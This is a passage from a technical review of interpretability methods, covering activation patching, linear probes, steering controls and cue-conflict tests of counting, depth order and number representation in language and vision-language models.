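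One experiment compared a picture of two objects, A and B, with the same picture without B. In the early layers, inserting B's activations into the one-object picture changed the model's answer from one to two, as expected. In the middle layers, inserting A's activations from the two-object picture into the one-object picture also changed the answer to two, even though A appears in both pictures. The reverse patch changed the answer from two to one. A's token must therefore have contained some information about the rest of the picture.

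Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. The probe results conflicted with the patching results at three of these four places.

| Place | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
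| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

They tentatively suggest that the network is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers. Patching the CLS token at that stage has no effect because later layers continue to add to it. The transfer is over by the final layers, so the object tokens no longer matter, however much information they contain.

Patches in the middle layers transferred the count only roughly. In one test, the donor had a rectangle and two squares and the target had only the rectangle. Inserting the rectangle's activations raised the answer from one to two but never to three. This fits the weak probe results, though those results may understate what the tokens contain, because 750 training images is not much data for a probe on tokens with 768 dimensions.

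Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, found a similar transfer in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots in the same layout, and measured how often a patch changed the answer to the donor picture's count. Patching all the image tokens had a strong effect before layer 15. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the last token of the prompt rose to a peak at layer 23. *Getting to the Point* (2026) also reports that replacing the image tokens in the final layers of counting models has almost no effect on the answer. Che and colleagues distrust probes for this purpose because, with pictures this simple, a linear probe can read the count with over 99% accuracy before the model has processed anything.

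Hasani and colleagues used the model itself, rather than a trained probe, to decode counts from its activations. Their tool, CountScope, inserts a single activation into a short counting prompt and records which number the model gives. They applied it to lists of words and to pictures with up to nine shapes. In the word lists, each item's activations gave its place in the list. In the pictures, activations from background patches often gave the total more reliably than those from the objects.

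They then tested whether the model keeps a running count. They took the activations of the last *k* items in one list and inserted them in place of the first *k* items in another. If the model simply continues from the inserted count, its answer should be

source count + target count − *k*

With a source list of five, a target list of four and *k* = 2, the model should count the target's first two items as the fourth and fifth, and reach seven. In Qwen2.5 7B the causal influence score for this prediction was 0.90 when the question came before the list, but only 0.16 when it came after. The model apparently keeps a running count mainly when the prompt asks for one before giving the list.

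Hasani and colleagues found similar support by adding to the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations for third items from those for sixth items and added the difference to the activations of an item in third place, which moved the model's answer towards the one expected for a sixth item. For shifts of one to four places, the scores were 0.60 to 0.85 in the language model and 0.25 to 0.62 in the vision-language model. Differences computed from lists of fruit also worked on lists of animals, so the signal does not depend on the type of item.

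### Counting items or counting commas

Lists with more items have more commas, so commas are a rival cue. Hasani and colleagues gave every comma the activations of the first comma and left the items' activations unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance dropped by 0.75 for lists of one repeated word and by 0.97 for lists of different words. They conclude that the model relies heavily on separators as a shortcut.

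The patch alone does not establish this, because a comma's activations can include information from the items before it. The model could count items and store the total at the commas. The supplement reports a more direct test, which changes the commas in the text. On lists of a repeated word, Qwen2.5 was 92% accurate with ordinary commas. When the researchers repeated some of the commas, accuracy fell to 8% with the question after the list and 17% with the question before it. When they removed all the commas, accuracy was 97% and 100%, respectively.

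Misleading commas therefore distort this model's count, but it doesn't need commas to count repeated words. This resembles the distinction between preference and reliance in the dispute over shape and texture. Llama 3 appears to depend more on commas, since its accuracy fell from 94% to 19% and 25% without them.

### Readable values that the answer does not depend on

Arithmetic allows a sharper test because the intermediate values are known exactly. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. If *D* is the digit's position, counted from zero on the right, the answer is

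⌊*N*/*B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

For *N* = 500, *B* = 7 and *D* = 1, dividing 500 by 7 gives 71.4, which rounds down to 71, and dividing 71 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The transformers were 99.83% accurate on combinations of *N* and *B* that were not in their training data.

Linear probes at the position where *D* appears in the prompt predicted *B*ᴰ perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient *N*/*B*ᴰ. Darade and Thorat tested whether the network calculates the quotient there and passes it to the output positions. They patched only the information that the output positions receive from that position, using donors that differed from the target in one number at a time. If the output positions received the quotient, a donor with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer.

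| Donor differs in | Runs that keep the original answer | Runs that give the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore received *D* from this route but no usable information about *N* or *B*. The probes could already read much of the quotient in networks with random initial weights, so their success was partly unrelated to training. The result covers only this route. A search for a smaller set of connections that still solves the task found that *N*, *B* and *D* reach the output positions mostly separately. It did not fully explain what happens there, so the network could still calculate something like the quotient at the last stage.

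Other studies have divided up the features that a single probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model follows an instruction to answer factual questions deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features of which few are active at once, and ablated a chosen set *S* by subtracting each feature's contribution:

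**h**′ = **h** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ  (sum over the features in *S*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and **d**ᵢ is its direction. Ablating features that ranked highly both in the probe and in their influence on the answer changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating equally large sets of features that ranked highly only in the probe changed 6%, and ablating random sets changed 1%.

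The shared features were bound to have some effect, because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, on statements not used in the selection. The probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as far as the shared features did but changed fewer answers, which is more informative than the gap alone.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, report a cleaner separation between the features that feed a toxicity probe and those that feed the next word in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating features that fed only the probe lowered the probe's toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next word. Ablating features that fed only the next word changed that word every time and left the score at 101.8. For truthfulness, the two sets of features were harder to separate.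 Ablating the probe-only features lowered the score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word a quarter of the time. Both results concern a single next word, and the model might still use its toxicity signal for something else.

An ablation can also fail because the probe found a poor direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines directions that predict when a language model will give up its answer. In one model, the direction scored 0.632, which is better than chance, but ablating it had no effect. Ablating a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect, while ablating one that scored 0.778 in a third reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a weak probe followed by an ineffective ablation is poor evidence that the model does not use the property.

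### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can produce activations that no input would produce, and the network's response to these may reveal little about how it ordinarily works. Strong steering can create or hide an effect in this way. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a large push can make the model favor one answer letter, whatever that letter stands for. If the experimenter has balanced the letters across the choices, the shifts toward each choice cancel in the average, and a strong effect on the model's answers looks like no effect.

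Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a subspace patch can mislead even when donor and target are both ordinary inputs. Their simplest example is a network with an input *x*, three hidden units and an output *y*:

**h** = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃

The network passes its input through *h*₃ to the output unchanged. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

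We can also patch from a donor with *x* = 5 into a target with *x* = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that mixes the first two units and leaves out the third. The donor and target differ along this direction only because *h*₁ differs, but the patch changes *h*₂ too. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This equals the donor's output, but the patch produced it by changing *h*₂, which plays no part in normal operation.

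Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". To do this, it uses a signal for which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find the directions along which patching best reversed this signal. They searched in the hidden units of one MLP layer (a block that transforms each token separately) and in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds). They also removed the part of each direction that would not affect the MLP layer's output or, for the residual stream, the later computation.

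| Patch | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Replacing one direction within the MLP layer removed almost half the preference for the correct name, but replacing the whole layer had no such effect. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot affect the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

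Wu and colleagues regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information across units, and they reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction everyone accepts can also fail the check. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) isolates *h*₃, the unit that transmits the value. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

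That calculation depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and the patch then gives 5 again. But the same happens with their supposedly illusory direction, because the network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the connected part of both candidates lies along it. This small network therefore illustrates how the effect can arise but can't be used to test whether the check detects it.

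Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is about the size of the effect in GPT-2. They found an interchange intervention accuracy of about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, and they take the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also note that an intervention can remove much of the model's preference without changing its behaviour. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of a tiny preference but still favours that name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so a part matters if intervening on it consistently removes half the preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

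The two groups agree on most of the measurements, and both find a good signal in the residual stream. They disagree mainly about how to describe the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues note an equivalent description, in which the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, but they find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Under either description, patching the whole layer is a quick check. If patching the whole layer has no effect but patching a learned direction within it does, that direction is weak evidence about what the network normally uses.

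### Choosing a control direction

The simplest control is a random direction of the same length, but this can itself change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers events in generated stories, a random direction lowered the outcome measure by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at the next. At the first strength, the real direction moved the measure 23.7 points up or 17.8 points down relative to the random one, so it still had an effect of its own, but a comparison with no steering would have misstated the size of that effect.

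*SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering direction with three types of control:

- random directions of the same length
- random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most
- directions built from the same pairs of examples, with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random

The second type excludes directions along which activations hardly vary. The third uses the same construction procedure but is meant to remove the property, although some of the resulting directions may still partly align with the real one.

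Controls can also match the size of the disturbance. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested 109 steering settings against directions of the same length, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated text equally. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124, and all three controls had effects near zero. Zhang and colleagues matched the amount of activation that each ablation removed in Chameleon-7B. Ablating the real direction lowered navigation accuracy by 15.2 points more than logic accuracy, while ablating the matched directions gave a difference of −1.9 points.

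*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports results that did not survive such controls. Adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer depends on which option the expert had named. Linear directions explained 94% to 97% of the relevant variation in activations, so the named option was highly decodable. The effects of erasing those directions are measured on a scale where 1 is the effect of naming a different option.

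Erasing the real direction in Qwen3-8B had no detectable effect. The measured effect was about −0.00001, with a confidence interval that included zero. The control directions had 13 to 54 times that effect, but these ratios don't show that the controls mattered more, because dividing by a number so close to zero gives a huge ratio. The controls also removed 1.5 to 3.5 times as much activation. Ablation removes **h**·**v**, which can be large or small even when the direction has length one.

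In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the real direction had an effect of 0.0028, small but clearly above zero. In all three repetitions, this exceeded the effect of erasing a random direction drawn to match the spread of the activations. Eftekharizadeh then used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled labels. Erasing this direction removed about the same amount of activation and reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named, which the random control alone would not have revealed.

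A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the study's criterion in one test, which replaced the reading instead of erasing it. But the real edits in that test were about 3 and 12 times as large as those in the two controls, so their size could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these interventions failed to show that explanations use the named option, not that explanations never use it.

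### Which quantity did the patch change?

Even a patch that passes every control may have transferred a correlate of the intended quantity, as in the earlier example of apparent size and distance. When Che and colleagues added dots to a picture without moving the existing ones, they also added black area, so their patches could have transferred an area signal.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the same weakness. It suppresses the activations of black stones on Go boards and argues from the effect on the count that the model does not rely on spurious correlations or overall texture. But the stones are all the same size, so suppressing *k* of them removes both *k* objects and a proportional amount of black area. The experiment shows that the stones' activations affect the count, but a model that measured black area would give the same result.

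Number and area need to conflict in the donors, as they do in a cue-conflict test on whole pictures. Suppose the target has 4 dots of 100 pixels each, and the network answers correctly. If its signal tracks total area, we assume the network divides that area by the usual 100 pixels per dot.

| Donor picture | Answer if the signal follows number | Answer if the signal follows area |
|---|---|---|
| 8 dots of 100 pixels | 8 | 8 |
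| 8 dots of 50 pixels | 8 | 4 |
| 4 dots of 200 pixels | 4 | 8 |
| 8 dots of 25 pixels | 8 | 2 |

Only the first donor resembles those in the counting studies, and it can't distinguish between the hypotheses. Darade and Thorat's experiment was so informative because each of their donors changed only one number.

The same question arises in steering experiments with multiple-choice answers, where a direction may encode the answers' meaning or their letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering had an average standardised effect of 4.94 when the answers kept the letters they had when the researchers extracted the direction, and about zero when the letters were reversed. The effect should have stayed the same if the direction encoded only meaning and reversed if it encoded only letters, so an effect near zero suggests that the two influences roughly cancelled. If the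 researchers had tested only the original letters, the direction would have seemed to control the behaviour.

A donor that rules out area as an explanation may not rule out perimeter. Varying number, size and spacing independently across donors, as in the design of Testolin and colleagues, would show how strongly the signal that the network uses depends on each.

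## A complete worked case: which of two objects is closer

Zou and Marttinen ran every step of a cue-conflict test, from building the inputs to intervening on the signal. They asked eleven vision-language models from five families which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. The quantity tested is depth order, and the rival cues are apparent size and vertical position.

### Scenes in which size, height and depth disagree

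The rendered scenes show two simple solids in a room with a checkerboard floor. Zou and Marttinen chose each object's depth, apparent size and image position independently, then calculated how big the object had to be and where it had to hang in the room. They made four sets of 500 scenes.

| Set | Apparent size | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Closer object looks larger | Closer object is lower |
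| Size conflict | Closer object looks smaller | Equal to within a pixel |
| Vertical conflict | Equal to within 3% | Closer object is higher |
| Decorrelated | Unrelated to depth | Unrelated to depth |

They also selected 947 pairs of objects from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with depth-sensor readings. When one object in a photograph was clearly lower than the other, it was closer in 76.3% of pairs. When one looked clearly larger, it was closer in 58.1%. Vertical position is therefore a better guide than apparent size in these rooms, and using it can help a model judge which object is closer.

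### How far the answers follow the cues

Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was right on 94.4% of consistent scenes, 50.2% of size conflicts and 42.8% of vertical conflicts. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B got 7.4% of vertical conflicts right, so it nearly always chose the lower object. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 34.6% on size conflicts and 45.0% on vertical conflicts. Conflicts lowered accuracy less in photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2% on consistent scenes, 77.5% on size conflicts and 75.0% on vertical conflicts.

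The fall from 94.4% to 50.2% overstates the effect of size, because a size conflict reverses the size cue and also removes the help that the other cue gives in the consistent set. Scores well below 50% are clearer evidence that a model relies on a cue, since losing a helpful cue can reduce the model to guessing but can't make it systematically wrong. Further evidence comes from a graded test with the true depths fixed, where enlarging or lowering the farther object made the models steadily more likely to call it closer.

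Ordinary benchmarks barely reveal this weakness. In two of them, *Why Far Looks Up* found that the farther object was lower in the picture in only about 11% of depth questions. The study's own benchmark, SpatialTunnel, places objects anywhere on the floor, walls or ceiling of a corridor, so height doesn't predict distance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. For the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the averages were 0.95 and 0.88.

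Further training on two million spatial questions raised the conflict score of the small model NVILA-Lite-2B from 0.47 to 0.75, but its score on consistent pictures rose even more. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same data left its conflict score at about 0.35.

The strongest recent models make far fewer mistakes about which object is closer. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 on 600 photographs from the CV-Bench benchmark. They were 95% to 98% accurate overall. On the 88 photographs in which the lower object was farther away, accuracy was 10 to 22 percentage points lower than on the rest, and these photographs accounted for most of the errors. These photographs may also be harder for other reasons. In 16 rendered tests in which pedestals made height misleading, two models made no errors and the third made one.

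These models had more trouble comparing widths at different depths. Dan asked whether one object would fit through the gap between two others. A nearby object can look wider than a distant gap even if it would easily fit through it. On one set of scenes, with the models set to reason only briefly, their accuracy was 32 to 65 points lower when the widths in the picture were misleading. They answered almost every question correctly when given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation instead of the picture, so they could reason about the layout but had trouble recovering it from the picture.

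### Reading depth order from the objects' activations

To look for the right depth order in a model's activations, Zou and Marttinen averaged the activations of the image tokens that cover object A, did the same for object B, and took the difference:

**d** = **c**ᴀ − **c**ʙ

They trained a linear probe on this difference, using only decorrelated scenes. The probe supplies a direction **v** of length one, and the reading is

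*z* = **v**·**d**

A positive *z* means that A is closer, and a negative *z* means that B is.

This reading was correct in 99.0% of the rendered vertical-conflict scenes, including nearly all of those that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong. A probe was 83% to 92% accurate on photographs, depending on the layer. It was just as accurate on pairs of categories missing from its training data, so it had not simply learned that cups tend to be closer than sofas.

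Two further controls kept the direction, the question and the token positions but replaced the image, one with a plain grey image and the other with a different picture.

| Model and images | Conflict | Original image | Grey image | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rendered | Size | 99% | 52% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rendered | Vertical | 99% | 63% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | Size | 84% | 51% | 58% |
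| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | Vertical | 82.6% | 40.3% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rendered | Vertical | 99% | 32% | 52% |

The reading clearly depends on the image. But token positions remain when the image is grey, and a reading that ignored them should score about 50%. Scores of 40.3% and 32% on vertical conflicts suggest a bias towards reading the lower position as closer, while the 63% for Qwen3-VL-8B on rendered scenes suggests the opposite bias. Training on decorrelated scenes may therefore not have completely removed the effect of position, although unusual activations from a blank image could also explain these scores.

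A simpler explanation for the 40% on mismatched photographs is that the lower of two positions in another photograph usually shows something nearer. Even a perfect depth reading would therefore tend to disagree with the original label.

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the grey-image control to a model's answers. Each time, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose between two options for where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint.

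| Relation | Probe accuracy | Answers with the image | Answers with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on above and below, where the answers did not depend on the image. Strengthening the vertical signal raised accuracy by about 21 points with the original image and by 19 points with a grey one. An intervention can therefore improve a model's answers by amplifying a bias, in this case toward answering "above", without recovering hidden knowledge.

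Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe was reading this habit as well. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a constant preference cannot predict 94% of the answers when the more common answer is right only 69% of the time. The probe must have read something that varies between questions. It could be the image, or the objects' names, since lamps usually hang above tables. Running the probe on grey images, as Zou and Marttinen did, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

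The third row is harder to interpret. The model did worse than guessing with the image and close to guessing without it, so Liao and colleagues describe its depth signal as inverted. They suspect a conflict over what "front" and "back" mean, because the same model correctly judged which object was closer to the camera on another benchmark. But a misleading cue would produce the same pattern. LLaVA-OneVision's 7.4% on vertical conflicts would presumably also rise towards 50% if the image were blank. Sorting the front-or-behind questions by the objects' vertical positions would help decide between the two explanations.

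### Strengthening the reading

To see whether the depth signal could change the answer, Zou and Marttinen amplified it. At one layer, they changed the activations **h** of each object's tokens:

object A: **h**′ = **h** + α*m* sign(*z*)**v**

object B: **h**′ = **h** − α*m* sign(*z*)**v**

Here *m* is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer, and α sets the strength. If the two objects share no tokens, the reading changes from *z* to *z* + 2α*m* sign(*z*), so it keeps its sign and grows in magnitude. This *write-back* uses the model's own reading, never the true answer for the scene. The researchers chose the layer and strength on separate development data.

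They tried the write-back on nine models. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, vertical conflict | Photos, consistent | Photos, size conflict | Photos, vertical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.8 → 88.8 | 34.8 → 75.4 | 88.2 → 84.9 | 74.2 → 77.5 | 68.8 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 → 90.8 | 42.8 → 71.4 | 89.2 → 87.9 | 77.5 → 78.9 | 75.0 → 80.6 |
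| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.6 → 85.0 | 45.0 → 84.4 | 89.2 → 86.2 | 75.6 → 76.1 | 69.4 → 77.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0 → 83.6 | 7.4 → 47.0 | 86.2 → 85.2 | 53.1 → 65.1 | 46.5 → 61.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 43.8 → 77.6 | 48.8 → 77.4 | 89.5 → 84.9 | 66.5 → 72.7 | 68.8 → 73.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.2 → 73.2 | 23.2 → 48.6 | 84.6 → 84.6 | 66.5 → 68.4 | 54.9 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0 → 44.8 | 24.2 → 32.2 | 87.5 → 87.5 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
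| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2 → 51.8 | 34.0 → 37.6 | 85.2 → 78.4 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.6 → 53.4 | 46.8 → 57.0 | 86.9 → 78.0 | 64.1 → 57.4 | 52.8 → 47.2 |

The edit is large, which makes the controls important. For Qwen3-VL-8B on rendered scenes, α was 1, so the vector added to each object token was as long as an average activation vector.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, vertical conflict | Photos, size conflict | Photos, vertical conflict |
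|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50.2% | 42.8% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Random direction | 51.6% | 41.5% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| Depth direction, written at the answer position | 51.0% | 47.6% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Write-back | 90.8% | 71.4% | 78.9% | 80.6% |

On rendered scenes, both the direction and the place clearly matter, and reversing the direction reversed the effect. The photographs give much weaker evidence about the place, because the write-back leads the edit at the answer position by only four pairs out of 144 vertical conflicts.

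Writing to all the image tokens did not reproduce the effect either, but that control had little chance of working, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the difference between the two objects unchanged. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did correct spatial errors by editing all the image tokens. They amplified the vision encoder's layout information, which varies across the picture and extends into the background.

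The write-back shows that later layers can respond to the depth signal, but not that they normally rely on it. Before the edit, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers varied only weakly with *z* on rendered scenes but followed it on photographs. The photograph result is better evidence that the model normally uses the signal.

### Height and depth in the same direction

An edit along a depth direction might also change how the model represents height. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check. They placed objects at 16 grid positions and found the part of the activations at an object's name that varied with its position. Adding the pattern for a different position reversed a median of about 64% of left-or-right answers across 11 models, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

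In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patterns that differed only in height also changed answers about "front" and "behind". This shows that a direction found by varying one spatial property can control answers about another. It does not establish that the model treats higher objects as farther, because the paper is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "front" or with "behind".

*Why Far Looks Up* measured the connection by swapping the order of the two objects in a question and recording how the activations changed. Its index is zero if the changes for "far" and "above" are unrelated and positive if they point the same way. The index was 0.54 for NVILA-Lite-2B and 0.36 for RoboRefer, a model with the same base and far more spatial training. RoboRefer also got 60% of one benchmark's conflict questions right, compared with 27% for NVILA-Lite-2B. But the index came from photographs in which the farther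 object is usually higher, so a model that recorded height and depth separately and correctly could still score above zero.

Zou and Marttinen's direction is less likely to include height, because it came from decorrelated scenes. One could check this directly by asking the edited model which object is lower in the picture and which looks larger. If those answers changed too, the write-back might work by overwriting the misleading cue.

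### Where the write-back fails

The write-back moves answers towards the reading, so it should help only where the reading is right more often than the answer. On rendered vertical conflicts, Qwen3-VL-8B's reading was right 99% of the time and its answer 43%, so the write-back could correct many answers. On photographs of the same kind, the reading was right 83% of the time and the answer 75%, and the gain was 5.6 points. Where the cues agree, the answers are already good, and a wrong reading can make them wrong. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's new errors on consistent photographs were on pairs whose depth order the probe had misread.

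This probably explains the loss on CV-Bench. Even with a direction fitted to that benchmark's own images, the write-back lowered Qwen3-VL-8B from 95.7% to 93.5% and Qwen3-VL-32B from 95.5% to 93.6%. A reading about as accurate as the one on the indoor photographs would cause a loss like this. On SpatialTunnel, accuracy rose or fell by less than half a point. On conflicts from another benchmark, it rose from 69.2% to 84.6%, which is two more correct answers out of 13.

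Gemma 4's results need another explanation. On photographs, Gemma-4-12B's reading was right in 83% of conflicts of each kind, much more often than its answers were, but the write-back made the answers worse. Most of its new errors on consistent photographs also occurred when the reading was right. In InternVL3-38B, the edit changed no answers on the photographic size conflicts. Zou and Marttinen count these as failures of the intervention, not as signs that the depth signal is missing. That is fair, but the photographs also provide no evidence that the signal helps produce the answer in those models.

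Dan found a smaller effect on different scenes. Swapping two objects' depth values in Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B moved the answers in the expected direction. Even at four times its natural size, the swap reversed only 7% to 9% of answers, compared with 2% to 3% for random edits. The objects in these scenes stood on the ground, so farther objects also appeared higher in the image, and the edit could not separate depth from vertical position.

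### Distance, haze or brightness?

If a floating object is moved twice as far away and doubled in size, its outline in the picture stays the same. The outline therefore cannot reveal the object's depth when its true size is unknown. In the decorrelated scenes, apparent size and height don't reveal depth either. The probe was still almost perfect, so it must have used something else in the picture that depends on depth.

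Zou and Marttinen deliberately left such cues in. Fog makes distant objects paler, a light at the camera makes near ones brighter, and the floor and walls give the objects a setting. Training on decorrelated scenes did not favor a probe that used distance over one that used fog, because fog agreed with distance in every scene. A probe that used only each object's paleness could also have scored 99.0% on the vertical conflicts.

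Haze is easy to put in conflict with true distance. In a standard model, an object at distance *Z* keeps a fraction e^(−β*Z*) of its contrast, where β is the density of the haze. With β at 0.1 per metre, an object at 3 m keeps 74% and one at 5 m keeps 61%. An experimenter can swap these values without moving either object by rendering the near one in thicker haze and the far one in thinner haze. The probe has to stay frozen throughout.

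| Change to the scene | If the reading follows distance | If it follows the altered cue |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the haze on the two objects | Same sign | Opposite sign |
| Light the farther object more strongly | Same sign | Opposite sign |
| Replace the checkerboard with a plain floor | About the same | Weaker or near chance |

Suppose that exchanging the haze changes *z* from 4 to −2. If haze alone determined the reading, *z* would have gone to −4. It moved by 6 out of a possible 8, so haze has a cue weight of 0.75. Removing every cue would not help, because without the fog, the light and any shadows, nothing in the picture would reveal a floating object's depth, and any probe would fail.

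Images for a broader version of this test already exist. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, started from views in which an object's size and distance cancel out, then added one or two of nine cues, including haze, shadow and surface texture. The twelve models they tested, most of them older than those above, answered 47% to 56% of the questions correctly. Height and relative size helped most, at 54% each. The wording of the question affected the answers more than the choice of cue. These scores measure the models' answers, and a frozen probe might do much better. If the probe succeeded with haze alone but failed with each of the other cues alone, it would be detecting haze rather than distance.

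It is somewhat reassuring that a probe still reached 83% to 92% on the photographs, since fog is rare indoors. But Zou and Marttinen fitted a new direction for the write-back on photographs, using depth orders from another network as labels, so the directions fitted on rendered images and on photographs could depend on different cues. Applying the rendered-image direction unchanged to photographs would test whether the two have anything in common.

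It would also help to know how well a probe can predict depth from the image alone. In scenes without fog, Dan found that a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-VL-4B explained 93% of the variation in relative depth, while a linear probe on pixel measurements, such as each object's position and visible area, explained 87%. A more flexible method raised the pixel figure to 95%. For the foggy scenes, the matching baseline would be a probe given only each object's average brightness and contrast. If it came close to 99%, the decoding result would show that the model preserves those properties, but not that it computes distance from them.

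## The size of written numbers in language models

It was unclear which visual cue the depth-order probe had picked up, partly because a picture contains so many. A written number has fewer cues, but a language model might still represent only the number's form rather than its size. Form includes how many digits the number has, which digit comes first, and which digits it shares with another number, and it usually correlates with size. Among whole numbers in ordinary notation, a longer string always means a larger number, so separating length from size requires decimals, units or another notation. For example, 3.000 is a longer string than 12 but a smaller number, and 90 cm has a larger numeral than 1.2 m but is a shorter distance.

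### Similar in size or in spelling?

Size and form also disagree about which numbers are alike. The numbers 199 and 200 are almost equal but differ in every digit, while 100 and 200 differ in only one. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then fitted the ratings to two distances. *Edit distance* counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. The numerical distance is logarithmic:

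*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

The numerical distance between two numbers is one minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger. For 199 and 200, the edit distance is 3 and the numerical distance is 0.005. For 100 and 200, the edit distance is 1 and the numerical distance is 0.5.

The table gives the coefficient of determination, *R*², the share of the variation in ratings that each fit explains, averaged over the six models. The last column is the difference between the first two.

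| How the prompt presents the numbers | Both distances | Numerical distance only | Edit distance only | Gain from adding edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.726 | 0.608 | 0.214 | 0.118 |
| As integers, such as int(199) | 0.721 | 0.645 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| As text, such as str(199) | 0.620 | 0.411 | 0.310 | 0.209 |

The labels changed the relative influence of size and spelling, but both still mattered under either label. Llama 3.1 receives each of these numbers as a single token, not as separate digits, so it must have learned the spellings during training.

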